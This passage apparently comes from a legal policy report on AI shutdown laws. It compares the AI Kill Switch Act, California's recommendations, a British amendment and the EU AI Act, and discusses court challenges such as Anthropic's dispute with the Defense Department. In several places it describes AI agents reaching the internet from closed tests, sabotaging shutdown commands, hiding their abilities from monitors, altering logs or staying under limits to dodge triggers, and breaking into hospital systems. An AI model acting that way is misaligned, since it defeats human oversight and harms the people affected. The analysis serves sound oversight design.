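"Catastrophic risk" is a much harder trigger to apply. Under a definition like the one in California's SB 53, an official must predict what will happen and how bad it will be, and a judge has no measurement to check. Even the triggers in the table require some judgement, because access is unauthorised only if someone has recorded what was authorised. Failure to stop is probably the clearest signal, provided the law sets how quickly a system must stop.

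Measurable triggers suit runaway agents better than misuse by customers. A rule that paused any closed test whose agents reached the internet would have applied to OpenAI's agents by 8 July 2026, more than two days before they took data from Hugging Face's production systems. But none of the signals would have applied in the dispute over Fable 5, because officials feared what people might do with the model, not that the model was disobeying anyone.

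Another obstacle is that a developer's logs are private, whereas anyone can see a stock index. After the agent incidents of 2026, LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into companies' internal use of their models. An automatic trigger would need both. It would also need regular tests. The largest US trading firms, for example, must show every year that they can receive the messages that begin and end a halt.

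### False alarms and gaming

Serious incidents are rare, so even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose monitors across the industry raise 400 alarms a year and only four, or 1 percent, are real. If a real incident does $5 million of harm an hour, as in the earlier example, pausing on an alarm is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $50,000 an hour. Pausing a single agent might cost less than that, but pausing a commercial model whose absence costs $2 million an hour would not be worthwhile.

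Requiring a second signal before pausing the commercial model would help. Suppose the second signal appears in three of the four real incidents but in only four of the 396 false alarms. Then three of the seven remaining alarms, or 43 percent, are real. At that rate, pausing the commercial model prevents an expected $2.1 million of harm an hour, slightly more than the $2 million it costs. The stricter test misses one real incident, however, so the first signal alone should still trigger the narrower pause. The two signals must also be independent, because the second adds little if one software fault can cause both.

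The people and systems that a rule covers may try to get round it:

- A developer could authorise its agents to go almost anywhere, so that hardly any access would count as unauthorised.
- An agent could stay just below a spending limit or alter the logs.
- A competitor could deliberately set off an alarm to take a rival's product offline.

Exchanges reduce this risk by basing their circuit breakers on a broad index. The SEC preferred an index to a single traded product because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort one product's price. When the SEC approved the rule, the index had no completely independent backup, although its publisher calculated it at three separate sites. An AI trigger that relied only on the developer's logs would be more vulnerable, so an outside body should receive a copy of the logs that neither the developer nor its agents can alter.

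Lawmakers could also keep the exact thresholds secret. The European rules at issue in the nickel case required exchanges that allow computerised trading to publish their policies for controlling extreme price moves, but not the specific settings. An AI law could require the kinds of event that cause a pause to be made public, but the thresholds to be disclosed only to developers and judges. That would make the alarms harder for outsiders to exploit, though developers could still game them.

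### Pauses that end by themselves

A pause that ends automatically limits the downtime from a false alarm. If each of the 396 false alarms stopped one system for 15 minutes, the total downtime would be 99 hours a year, compared with about 171,000 hours if each led to an 18-day shutdown. The government also cannot prolong the pause by failing to answer the developer.

Automatic restarts are riskier for AI than for shares. Investors can use a 15-minute halt to reconsider, but an agent that has stolen passwords will still have them when it resumes. A legislature could let an ordinary pause end after 15 minutes unless a named official certified that the signal was real. The official could then extend the pause for up to 48 hours, after which it would end unless a judge approved keeping it in place. If a system had ignored a stop command, the developer should also have to show that the command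 now works before restarting the system.

The rule should not allow successive pauses for the same event, because that would recreate the 37 orders in *Sloan*. It also should not require every pause to freeze an agent instantly. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more damage by stopping there than by finishing the transfer, so the developer would need to plan a safe stopping point for each important task.

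## The proposed AI shutdown laws applied to one incident

The leading plans for AI shutdown laws rely on an official's decision instead of an automatic pause. Of the four schemes compared below, only the European Union's is in force. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives, California has recommendations but no bill, and the British government has rejected an amendment that would have let it take the power to order shutdowns.

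### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In the draft of 13 July from U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security issues the order, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the company. The Secretary must also find that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

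- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down
- unintended behaviour by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order against Fable 5 would probably have failed this test, since none of the four kinds of incident had happened.

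The bill covers only companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The aviation timetable uses the same two periods, but an independent board answers the request.

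The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to ask the Secretary for reconsideration first, and doing so could delay the case. In *TeleSTAR v. FCC* (1989), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a petition as "incurably premature" because the company that filed it was still waiting for the agency to reconsider. If that rule applied, a company that asked the Secretary to reconsider would have to wait up to five more days to petition the court.

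Only the company that receives the order has this right to petition, so a customer like Legion would need another basis for suing. Unlike export law, the bill does not exclude ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge could consider whether the order was arbitrary.

A developer that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That may not be enough to deter a large developer. In the earlier invented example, a shutdown cost $2 million an hour, or $48 million a day. If the developer bore half of that, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The government would then need to ask a court to enforce the order, which the bill allows.

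### California's recommendations

In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to study whether a "kill switch" for frontier models, checked regularly by an independent organisation, would be feasible and effective. He did not ask what role the courts should have.

The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California announced on 18 November, go further than a built-in switch. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. A shutdown order would take effect at once, pending judicial review, but a company could contest other corrective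 orders before obeying them.

Reserving immediate effect for the gravest cases makes sense, but it could encourage officials to issue the wrong order. Suppose cutting an agent's internet access would stop the harm. If that counts as an ordinary corrective order, the developer can contest it while the agent keeps running. An official who needs to act immediately would have to order a full shutdown, which would do far more damage to customers. A bill could avoid this by letting emergency orders of any severity take effect immediately and giving the company the same fast review of each.

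The phrase "pending judicial review" also leaves open who must start the review. The state might have to bring every shutdown before a judge, or the company might have to sue. If the company has to sue, an order that nobody challenges would remain in force without any judge having seen it.

These are still recommendations. Newsom has promoted them as a blueprint for state legislation, according to Johnson. The next legislative session begins on 7 December 2026 and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

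### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security duties for essential services and the technology companies that supply them. In *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. His supporters included Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

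The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". That term covers a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate.

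The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel the government's requirements, add new ones, and order compensation. On paper this is the strongest court review of the four schemes. But the amendment allows this review only after officials use a separate enforcement power, which lets them close premises or switch off systems when they suspect an offence. An operator that obeyed the minister's direction immediately would never face enforcement, so it would not get this remedy. It could still seek ordinary judicial review, but English courts seldom award damages in those cases. The compensation rule therefore favours operators that resist, even though an emergency law needs operators to comply quickly.

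It is also unclear whether ignoring a shutdown direction would be an offence. The amendment makes it an offence to break the rules it requires for data centres, on matters such as shutdown equipment, secure communications and emergency exercises. It doesn't expressly make it an offence to ignore a direction, although the detailed regulations could do so.

The House of Commons debated new clauses to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 16 June (Hansard, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords were still calling for a shutdown power (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government refused on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). The government reasoned that blocking a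 dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing the BBC).

This is a good objection when an agent runs abroad, because a minister in London could shut every British data centre without stopping an attack from Virginia. It is weaker when the agent runs in Britain, where switching off the right machines might end the attack.

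The government has also sought a power that relies partly on cutting off use within the UK. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister direct essential services to stop using a supplier's goods or services because of a risk to national security. The minister could probably use this power to make hospitals disconnect a particular AI model. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally have to consult the service and the supplier and give reasons, but both duties have exceptions for national security.

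Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a full appeal to a tribunal, but only against penalties and findings that someone had broken the rules. According to UK Parliament, the tribunal would reconsider the merits instead of applying the narrower tests of judicial review. A hospital that obeyed the direction would have no penalty or finding to appeal.

On 19 October the government proposed a further amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspectors could help identify a dangerous agent sooner, but they would need another legal power to stop it.

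### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the enforcement powers in Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as agents, and Article 93 covers the general-purpose models inside them.

Article 79 works in stages:

1. A national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the act.
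2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
3. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority imposes provisional measures, which can include removing the system from the national market.
4. Other member states and the European Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified.

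If someone objects, the Commission must decide within six months of learning about the measure whether it was justified. The Commission can use the national authority's powers itself when one company makes both the system and the underlying model.

The second step may rule out many emergencies, because the authority must find that the system violates a duty under the act. Most of the detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, and in May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to start them in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission's proposal did not rewrite Articles 79 or 93, but delaying the duties leaves fewer violations for an authority to find under Article 79. An ordinary office agent that broke into computers might be plainly dangerous without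 violating any duty that applied to it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The article sets a stricter condition for milder safety measures, which the Commission can request only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU. The Commission would still have to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law, but the article itself would give a court little guidance. Although these measures are called requests, a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

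An older EU regulation on product safety gives companies procedural rights under both articles. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Neither the US bill nor the British amendment gives the company a comparable right to be heard.

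### The schemes side by side

In the table, "gap" means the text contains no rule on the point. For California, "no bill" means legislators would still have to write one.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California | British amendment | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | Government minister | National authority (79) or Commission (93) |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Emergency; company refuses to act | Reasonable grounds to believe in a catastrophic risk | Risk and a breach of the act (79); "necessary and appropriate" (93) |
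| Duty to consult the company | Gap | No bill | Gap | 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Written reasons | Gap; report to Congress, with no deadline | No bill | To Parliament in 7 days; to the operator after enforcement | Yes |
| Expiry date | Gap | No bill | Gap | Gap |
| First independent look | If the company petitions | After a shutdown, before other orders | If the operator applies | If the company sues |
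| Court | D.C. Circuit | No bill | High Court | National court (79) or EU General Court (93) |
| Stay | Not during reconsideration; gap for the court | Shutdown continues during review | Gap | Not automatic in EU courts; national law for 79 |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day | No bill | Criminal offence; gap on the maximum | National rules (79); up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (93) |
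| Compensation | Gap | No bill | Possible after enforcement | Gap; general EU law requires a serious breach |

The company may still be protected where a bill has a gap. For instance, a US court of appeals can suspend an agency order under its general powers, even though the bill does not mention stays. But courts do not normally add an expiry date that the legislature left out.

### One incident, hour by hour

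Suppose all the proposals have become law, and a large developer sells an AI agent to businesses. At hour 0, the agent starts breaking into a hospital group's computers without anyone telling it to. The hospitals notice at hour 6. Investigators identify the developer at hour 20, and an official issues an order at hour 24. The agent is not part of a test, and it runs in the official's country.

The order would have a stronger legal basis under some schemes than others. The US bill would let the Secretary act because the agent is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In California, officials would first have to ask the developer to stop the agent, and if the developer agreed at hour 21, no order would be needed. A British minister would have to believe that the intrusions threatened large-scale disruption, which is plausible for a hospital group but would not be for a small law firm.

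In the EU, an authority using Article 79 would have four hours to evaluate the agent, find a violation, set a very short deadline and wait for the developer to miss it. Article 93 would be more realistic because it has fewer stages. Under either article, the authority would have to rely on urgency to avoid giving the developer the usual 10 working days. If it gave the developer that time from hour 20, it could not issue the order until about hour 356. At the invented rate of $5 million an hour, the extra 332 hours would add about $1.7 billion in harm.

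| | First allows an independent look | First requires one |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hour 24, by the D.C. Circuit | Never, unless the company petitions by hour 1,464 |
| California | Hour 24, by a judge | Unsettled: depends on who must start the review |
| British amendment | Hour 24, by the High Court | No judge; a report to Parliament by hour 192 |
| EU, Article 79 | Hour 24, by a national court | Never, unless the company sues or another authority objects |
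| EU, Article 93 | Hour 20, by a scientific panel; hour 24, by the General Court | Never, unless the company sues |

The US bill gives the company 60 days (1,440 hours) from the order to petition the court, so it can challenge an order issued at hour 24 until hour 1,464. If the company goes to the Secretary first, it can file as late as hour 72, and the Secretary can take until hour 192 to answer. By then, a mistaken shutdown would have lasted 168 hours and cost $336 million at the earlier rate of $2 million an hour, and no independent person would have reviewed it.

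The scientific panel in the last row, a group of independent experts, can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. They must identify the developer in the alert, so they could not send it before hour 20. They advise on the danger and cannot overturn an order. Still, the EU is the only one of the four with a defined route for independent technical advice before an official acts. California's verification organisations might also know the model well by then, but their main task would be to check the shutdown mechanism in advance.

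Parliament's role in Britain is harder to classify. MPs are legally independent of the minister, though a government usually has a majority in the Commons. MPs could expose weak reasons for the order within eight days of the first intrusion, but they would not have to decide whether it was lawful.

The right-hand column matters more than the left, because companies often do not sue even when they have the right to. Anthropic, Cruise and OpenAI all needed a regulator's goodwill to resume business, and none of them went to court over the shutdowns described earlier. If legislators want a judge to review every shutdown, they have to require the government to bring each one to court. A rule like the one for pen registers, under which an order lapses unless a judge approves it within 48 hours, would require independent review by hour 72.

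None of this would have helped the hospitals during the first day. The agent did $5 million of harm an hour, which came to $120 million before the order, including $100 million before anyone knew whose agent it was. The US bill's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would not have identified the developer any sooner.

### Writing an order that a judge can check

A judge who reviews the shutdown weeks later will depend on choices that legislators made before the incident and officials made on the day.

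A law's trigger determines what the judge can verify. Records can confirm or disprove a claim such as "the agent used a password that nobody gave it." But officials could not have determined in time whether the damage had reached the US bill's $100 million threshold, because no hospital could estimate its losses accurately enough within a day. At $5 million an hour, the hospital incident would have crossed the threshold at hour 20, while at $4 million an hour, the damage would have been only $96 million when the order was issued.

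The bill's loss-of-control category doesn't require counting money, but it is extremely broad. An agent that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood its goal could arguably meet the definition. If almost any malfunction satisfies the trigger, the judge can't use it to distinguish an emergency from a nuisance. The category would be more useful if it required an observable act, such as unauthorised access or resistance to a stop command, together with a risk of serious harm.

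Small differences in wording also affect how far courts defer to ministers. The British amendment requires "reasonable grounds to believe", whereas ministers' own proposal on suppliers depends on what the minister "considers". Judges have sometimes ignored this difference in wartime. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), the Home Secretary could detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" they were hostile, and the House of Lords held that an honest belief was enough. Later judges rejected that reading, so a modern court would probably ask whether reasonable grounds actually existed. A statute could remove the remaining doubt by stating that the court must decide this for itself.

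Legislators should also require the least severe measure that would be enough. Under the US bill, the action need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Withdrawing a model might be proportionate to an attack on hospitals even if suspending one account would have stopped it. The bill contains a graded list of milder steps, but it requires the Secretary to consider them when writing rules for companies, not when issuing an order. A better clause would require the official issuing the order to explain why each milder step on the list would not work or would take too long.

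If an official picks the narrowest measure and the agent has a second account, the intrusions continue. Courts should therefore judge the order by what a reasonable official at hour 24 would have expected to be enough, and the official should be free to issue a broader order if the first one fails.

The government needs to record its reasons for a shutdown order when it issues the order. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a US court can generally uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons that officials had supplied nine months after ending protection for some young immigrants. The rule is particularly important under the AI Kill Switch Act, because cases would go straight to an appeals court, which normally hears no witnesses. Yet the bill does not require the Secretary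 to give the company written reasons.

The British deadline of seven days for a report to Parliament, though prompt by ordinary standards, leaves time for hindsight to shape the report. By hour 192, investigators may have found that the agent had reached a blood bank, and the minister could be tempted to cite this as a reason for an order issued a week earlier. A one-page record completed at hour 24 would be more reliable. It could list what officials knew, who told them, what they did not know, which milder measures they rejected and when they signed.

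Preserved logs let the judge check that page against what happened. The US bill is the strongest of the four on this point because it requires the company to keep both the telemetry and the model's weights. With the weights, experts can run the agent again in isolation and see whether it still tries to break in. But the duty begins only when the order arrives. If the developer's servers delete detailed records after 12 hours, those from before hour 12 will be gone by hour 24, including records of the first intrusion and its discovery. The duty should begin when the developer first learns of a possible incident, and developers should keep detailed records long enough that the relevant ones still exist at that point.

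The hospitals' logs show what the agent reached, the cloud provider's logs show where it ran, and the agency's messages show what officials believed. The bill's preservation duty does not cover any of these records. An order could name companies besides the developer that must preserve records, and the statute could bind the agency too. The EU requires developers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must not alter the system in ways that could affect the investigation until they have told the authorities. These duties would help a judge, but they often would not cover an ordinary office agent.

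An expiry date keeps the judge's decision from coming too late to matter, provided it applies to the order itself. The British government's proposal on suppliers instead puts the time limit on the regulations that authorise an order. In an urgent case, ministers could make regulations without Parliament's prior approval to add organisations to the list of those they may direct. The regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. According to UK Parliament, the lapse would not affect anything already done under the regulations. A direction issued on the first day could therefore remain in force after they lapsed.

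In the hospital case, the order could state that it expires at hour 72 unless a judge extends it. The government would have two days to present the page from hour 24 and the first results from the logs. If those showed that the developer had cut off the agent's access and changed the stolen passwords, the judge could let the order lapse, or keep it only for the accounts that investigators had not yet checked.

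## Asking a court to lift an order that is in force

If an order has no expiry date and the government has no duty to take it to court, it stays in force unless officials withdraw it or somebody sues to have it lifted. The fullest US example of such a suit is Anthropic's challenge to the Defense Department, which declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Two courts heard the dispute and reached opposite results. The declaration kept Anthropic out of defence work, but other customers could still use its AI model, Claude, so this was not a shutdown. The judges still had to weigh a predicted danger from a frontier model against its developer's losses, as they would in a shutdown case.

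### Anthropic against the Defense Department

In late 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Two letters dated 3 March formalized the designation, each under a different statute, according to the court opinion reposted as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

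Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, in different courts because the cases involved different statutes. It challenged the letter issued under section 3252 of title 10 in the federal trial court for Northern California. It filed the other case in the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction under section 4713 of title 41, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains.

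| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: injunction granted | 8 April: stay refused |
| Days after the 3 March letters | 23 | 36 |
| Ruling on lawfulness | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Days after the letters | 177 | 206 |

The first ruling came 23 days after the formal designation, or 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. Judge Rita Lin delayed her injunction by seven days, presumably to let the government appeal. This pace was fast for a federal court, but the order against Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

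The government appealed the March injunction without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The California ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

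### Who can sue, and in which court

A challenger in federal court must show a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling would probably repair. The developer that received the order can show this easily. A customer has a harder argument because the order binds someone else, but *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) supports it. In that case, the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules for car makers, because rules that reduce sales of petrol cars predictably reduce sales of petrol. An order to withdraw a model just as predictably cuts off a customer, such as a law firm, that pays for it.

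Individual users can make the same argument if the order names the model. They would struggle if officials had only pressured the developer in private. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social-media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts lacked standing, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them.

Who sues also affects who gets the model back. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A hospital that sues alone might regain access only for itself, but if the developer sued and won, it could probably serve everyone again. The Court did not decide whether a judge who sets aside an agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act does so for the whole country, so a customer has reason to ask the judge to set the order aside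 as well as for an injunction.

The statute that authorizes the order usually determines which court hears the challenge. If the statute doesn't name a court, the challenger goes to a federal trial court, where judges can hear witnesses. If the statute sends cases straight to an appeals court, the challenger must avoid filing too early, the mistake in *TeleSTAR*. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider the designation while its first petition was pending. After the department answered, the company filed a second petition and joined it to the first, probably in case the first was premature.

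### What to ask for on the first day

A developer whose model is offline should ask for several things at once:

- a temporary restraining order or, in an appeals court, an administrative stay, which freezes the order briefly while the judges read the papers
- a narrower alternative, such as access for hospitals only
- the government's unclassified evidence, and the preservation of its messages and logs
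- fixed dates for the government's answer and the next hearing

The federal appeals rules normally require a challenger to ask the agency for a stay before asking a court. The developer can email that request the same day and tell the court why it can't wait for a reply.

The request for fixed dates may save the most time. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay on 11 March, and the court gave the government until 19 March to respond, according to the docket. The two sides finished their arguments on 23 March, and the judges ruled 16 days later. A court could shorten the first 12 days to two or three if the developer explained what harm each day of delay was causing.

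The evidence will be mostly sworn written statements. An engineer can explain what it would take for the alleged danger to occur and how the developer has dealt with it, a finance officer can set out the losses, and customers can describe what has stopped working. The developer should check these statements against what it is telling the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reassured people that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) quoted him when it questioned the size of the company's losses.

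### The tests for a stay and an injunction

The test for a stay comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case. A judge considers whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and what the public interest requires. The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent. A preliminary injunction, unlike a stay, tells officials what they must or must not do, but the *Winter* test for granting one uses nearly the same factors.

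**Probable success.** Emergency powers over AI are new, so a judge will have few precedents. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's case raised "novel and difficult questions" and refused the stay without answering them. So a developer can be denied a stay without learning whether the order is lawful. At this stage, arguing that the official broke a clear procedural rule is safer than arguing for a new reading of the statute.

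Courts do not usually treat lost money as **irreparable harm**, because the losing party can repay it. But courts usually cannot make the federal government repay it, so the D.C. Circuit accepted Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable. A developer whose main product is offline could easily meet this requirement.

**Harm to the public** was the deciding factor in the D.C. Circuit's refusal. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict. In the same dispute, Lin gave more weight to Anthropic's constitutional rights and to the fear the government's actions had caused among other contractors.

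This factor would be even harder to assess in a shutdown case, because a quiet period with the model off does not show whether the model was dangerous. Meanwhile, the judge would see the company's losses grow, but would also worry more about being blamed for a disaster.

Restoring limited access can produce the missing evidence. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous and lets 20 closely monitored customers use it for two weeks. If a dangerous model would misbehave often enough to cause a detectable incident in 80 percent of such trials, two weeks without one lowers the chance of danger to about 8 percent. If the danger is a rare catastrophe that would show up in only 10 percent of trials, the same result lowers the chance to about 28 percent, so the judge learns little.

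Lin's injunction had a similar effect. By August it had blocked the designation for over five months, and she noted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government had shown no resulting harm. That was fair evidence that there was no urgent threat, though sabotage in a future war would not have shown up in those months.

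### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

France has a faster procedure, the *référé-liberté*. A judge can order any measure needed to protect a basic freedom if a public authority has infringed it in a serious and plainly unlawful way. The law calls for a ruling within 48 hours but sets no penalty for a late one. The protected freedoms include expression and running a business, so both users and a developer could try it.

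In May 2024 the French prime minister blocked TikTok throughout New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during deadly riots. The government announced the block on 15 May. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Human Rights League and several residents asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend it. On 23 May the court's urgent-applications judge refused, finding that the applicants had not shown how the block was harming them immediately and concretely. The judge also noted that other social networks and the news media were still available. The government lifted the block on 29 May.

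On 1 April 2025 the same court annulled the decision. It accepted that exceptional circumstances could justify cutting off a social network even without a specific law, but only temporarily and only if no milder technical measure was immediately available. The prime minister had blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest lasted, without making the block conditional on there being no milder measure.

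The first ruling came 8 days after the announcement, much sooner than in Anthropic's case, but the final one took 321 days, much longer than either US court needed. The quick first ruling did not help TikTok's users, because the urgent procedure required them to show first that they needed relief urgently, and they failed to do so. Yet the block was eventually overturned for a simple flaw, which a judge could have examined on 23 May by asking which milder measures officials had tried. The answer would have required no expert evidence.

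The case also suggests that users of a disabled AI model should bring evidence of specific harm to an urgent hearing. A general complaint about lost access will probably fail, but a clinic has a much better chance if it can identify the appointments it has cancelled and explain why no other model can do the work this week.

### Testing technical and secret evidence quickly

A dispute may depend on a narrow fact that two or three witnesses can settle, even though a judge cannot learn how a frontier model works in an afternoon. In Anthropic's case, the department's main fear was that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of government business swore that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. They added that an installed model does not change on its own, and that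 the department tests each new model before using it.

Faced with these statements, the government changed its position within days. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, on 24 March, he dropped that claim and discussed the risk from updates instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by August, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Michael had also emailed the company the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a hostile party.

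When sworn statements conflict, a trial judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge should give the expert a narrow question with a measurable answer, such as whether a developer's repair blocks a reported bypass. The expert could test the repaired model on isolated machines while engineers from both sides watch. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the technique probably succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. The test would not cover other techniques, so the government could still argue that another bypass exists, but it would have to explain why it thought so.

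An appeals court depends more on asking good questions in writing. In April, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The government later updated statements in its own brief and declaration, in a letter sent to the court a week before oral argument. If the court had ruled before then, it would have had to rely on the earlier versions.

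Secret evidence is harder to challenge because the developer cannot see it. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), holding that the Treasury should have given a charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it.

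A closed hearing with cleared lawyers would suit an AI case because the lawyers could question the government's experts. But clearances take time. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance for its facilities followed 18 months of vetting. A developer that expects such an order needs cleared lawyers beforehand, and a court could keep a list of lawyers who have clearance.

The judge can also decline to rely on the secret material, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Sometimes less is secret than officials imply. The government defended its silence towards Anthropic partly by citing a power to limit disclosure, then filed its entire record on the public docket.

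### A narrower order instead of a yes or no

A judge who is unsure about a danger can lift only part of an order. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the designation and the president's instruction, but left the Defense Department free to stop using Claude and hire another supplier by lawful means. It also required the government to report within 11 days on how it had complied. Anthropic had to deposit only $100 against the government's possible losses.

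This made the injunction much easier to defend. The D.C. Circuit refused a stay largely because it thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier. A challenger that proposes a narrow order at the start may remove the government's best argument, although the D.C. Circuit also worried about contractors using Claude on military work.

For a disabled model, the judge could restore access for known organisations or leave one capability switched off. The Commerce Department did something similar with Mythos 5, letting around 100 organisations use it again after two weeks, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The developer could agree to keep detailed logs, and the judge could let the government return to court on an hour's notice.

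Some statutes help developers by requiring officials to consider milder measures. Section 3252 requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth signed such a finding, but Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone had considered alternatives. A developer should list the alternatives in its first filing, so that the government must answer each one.

### Deference to predictions and to readings of the law

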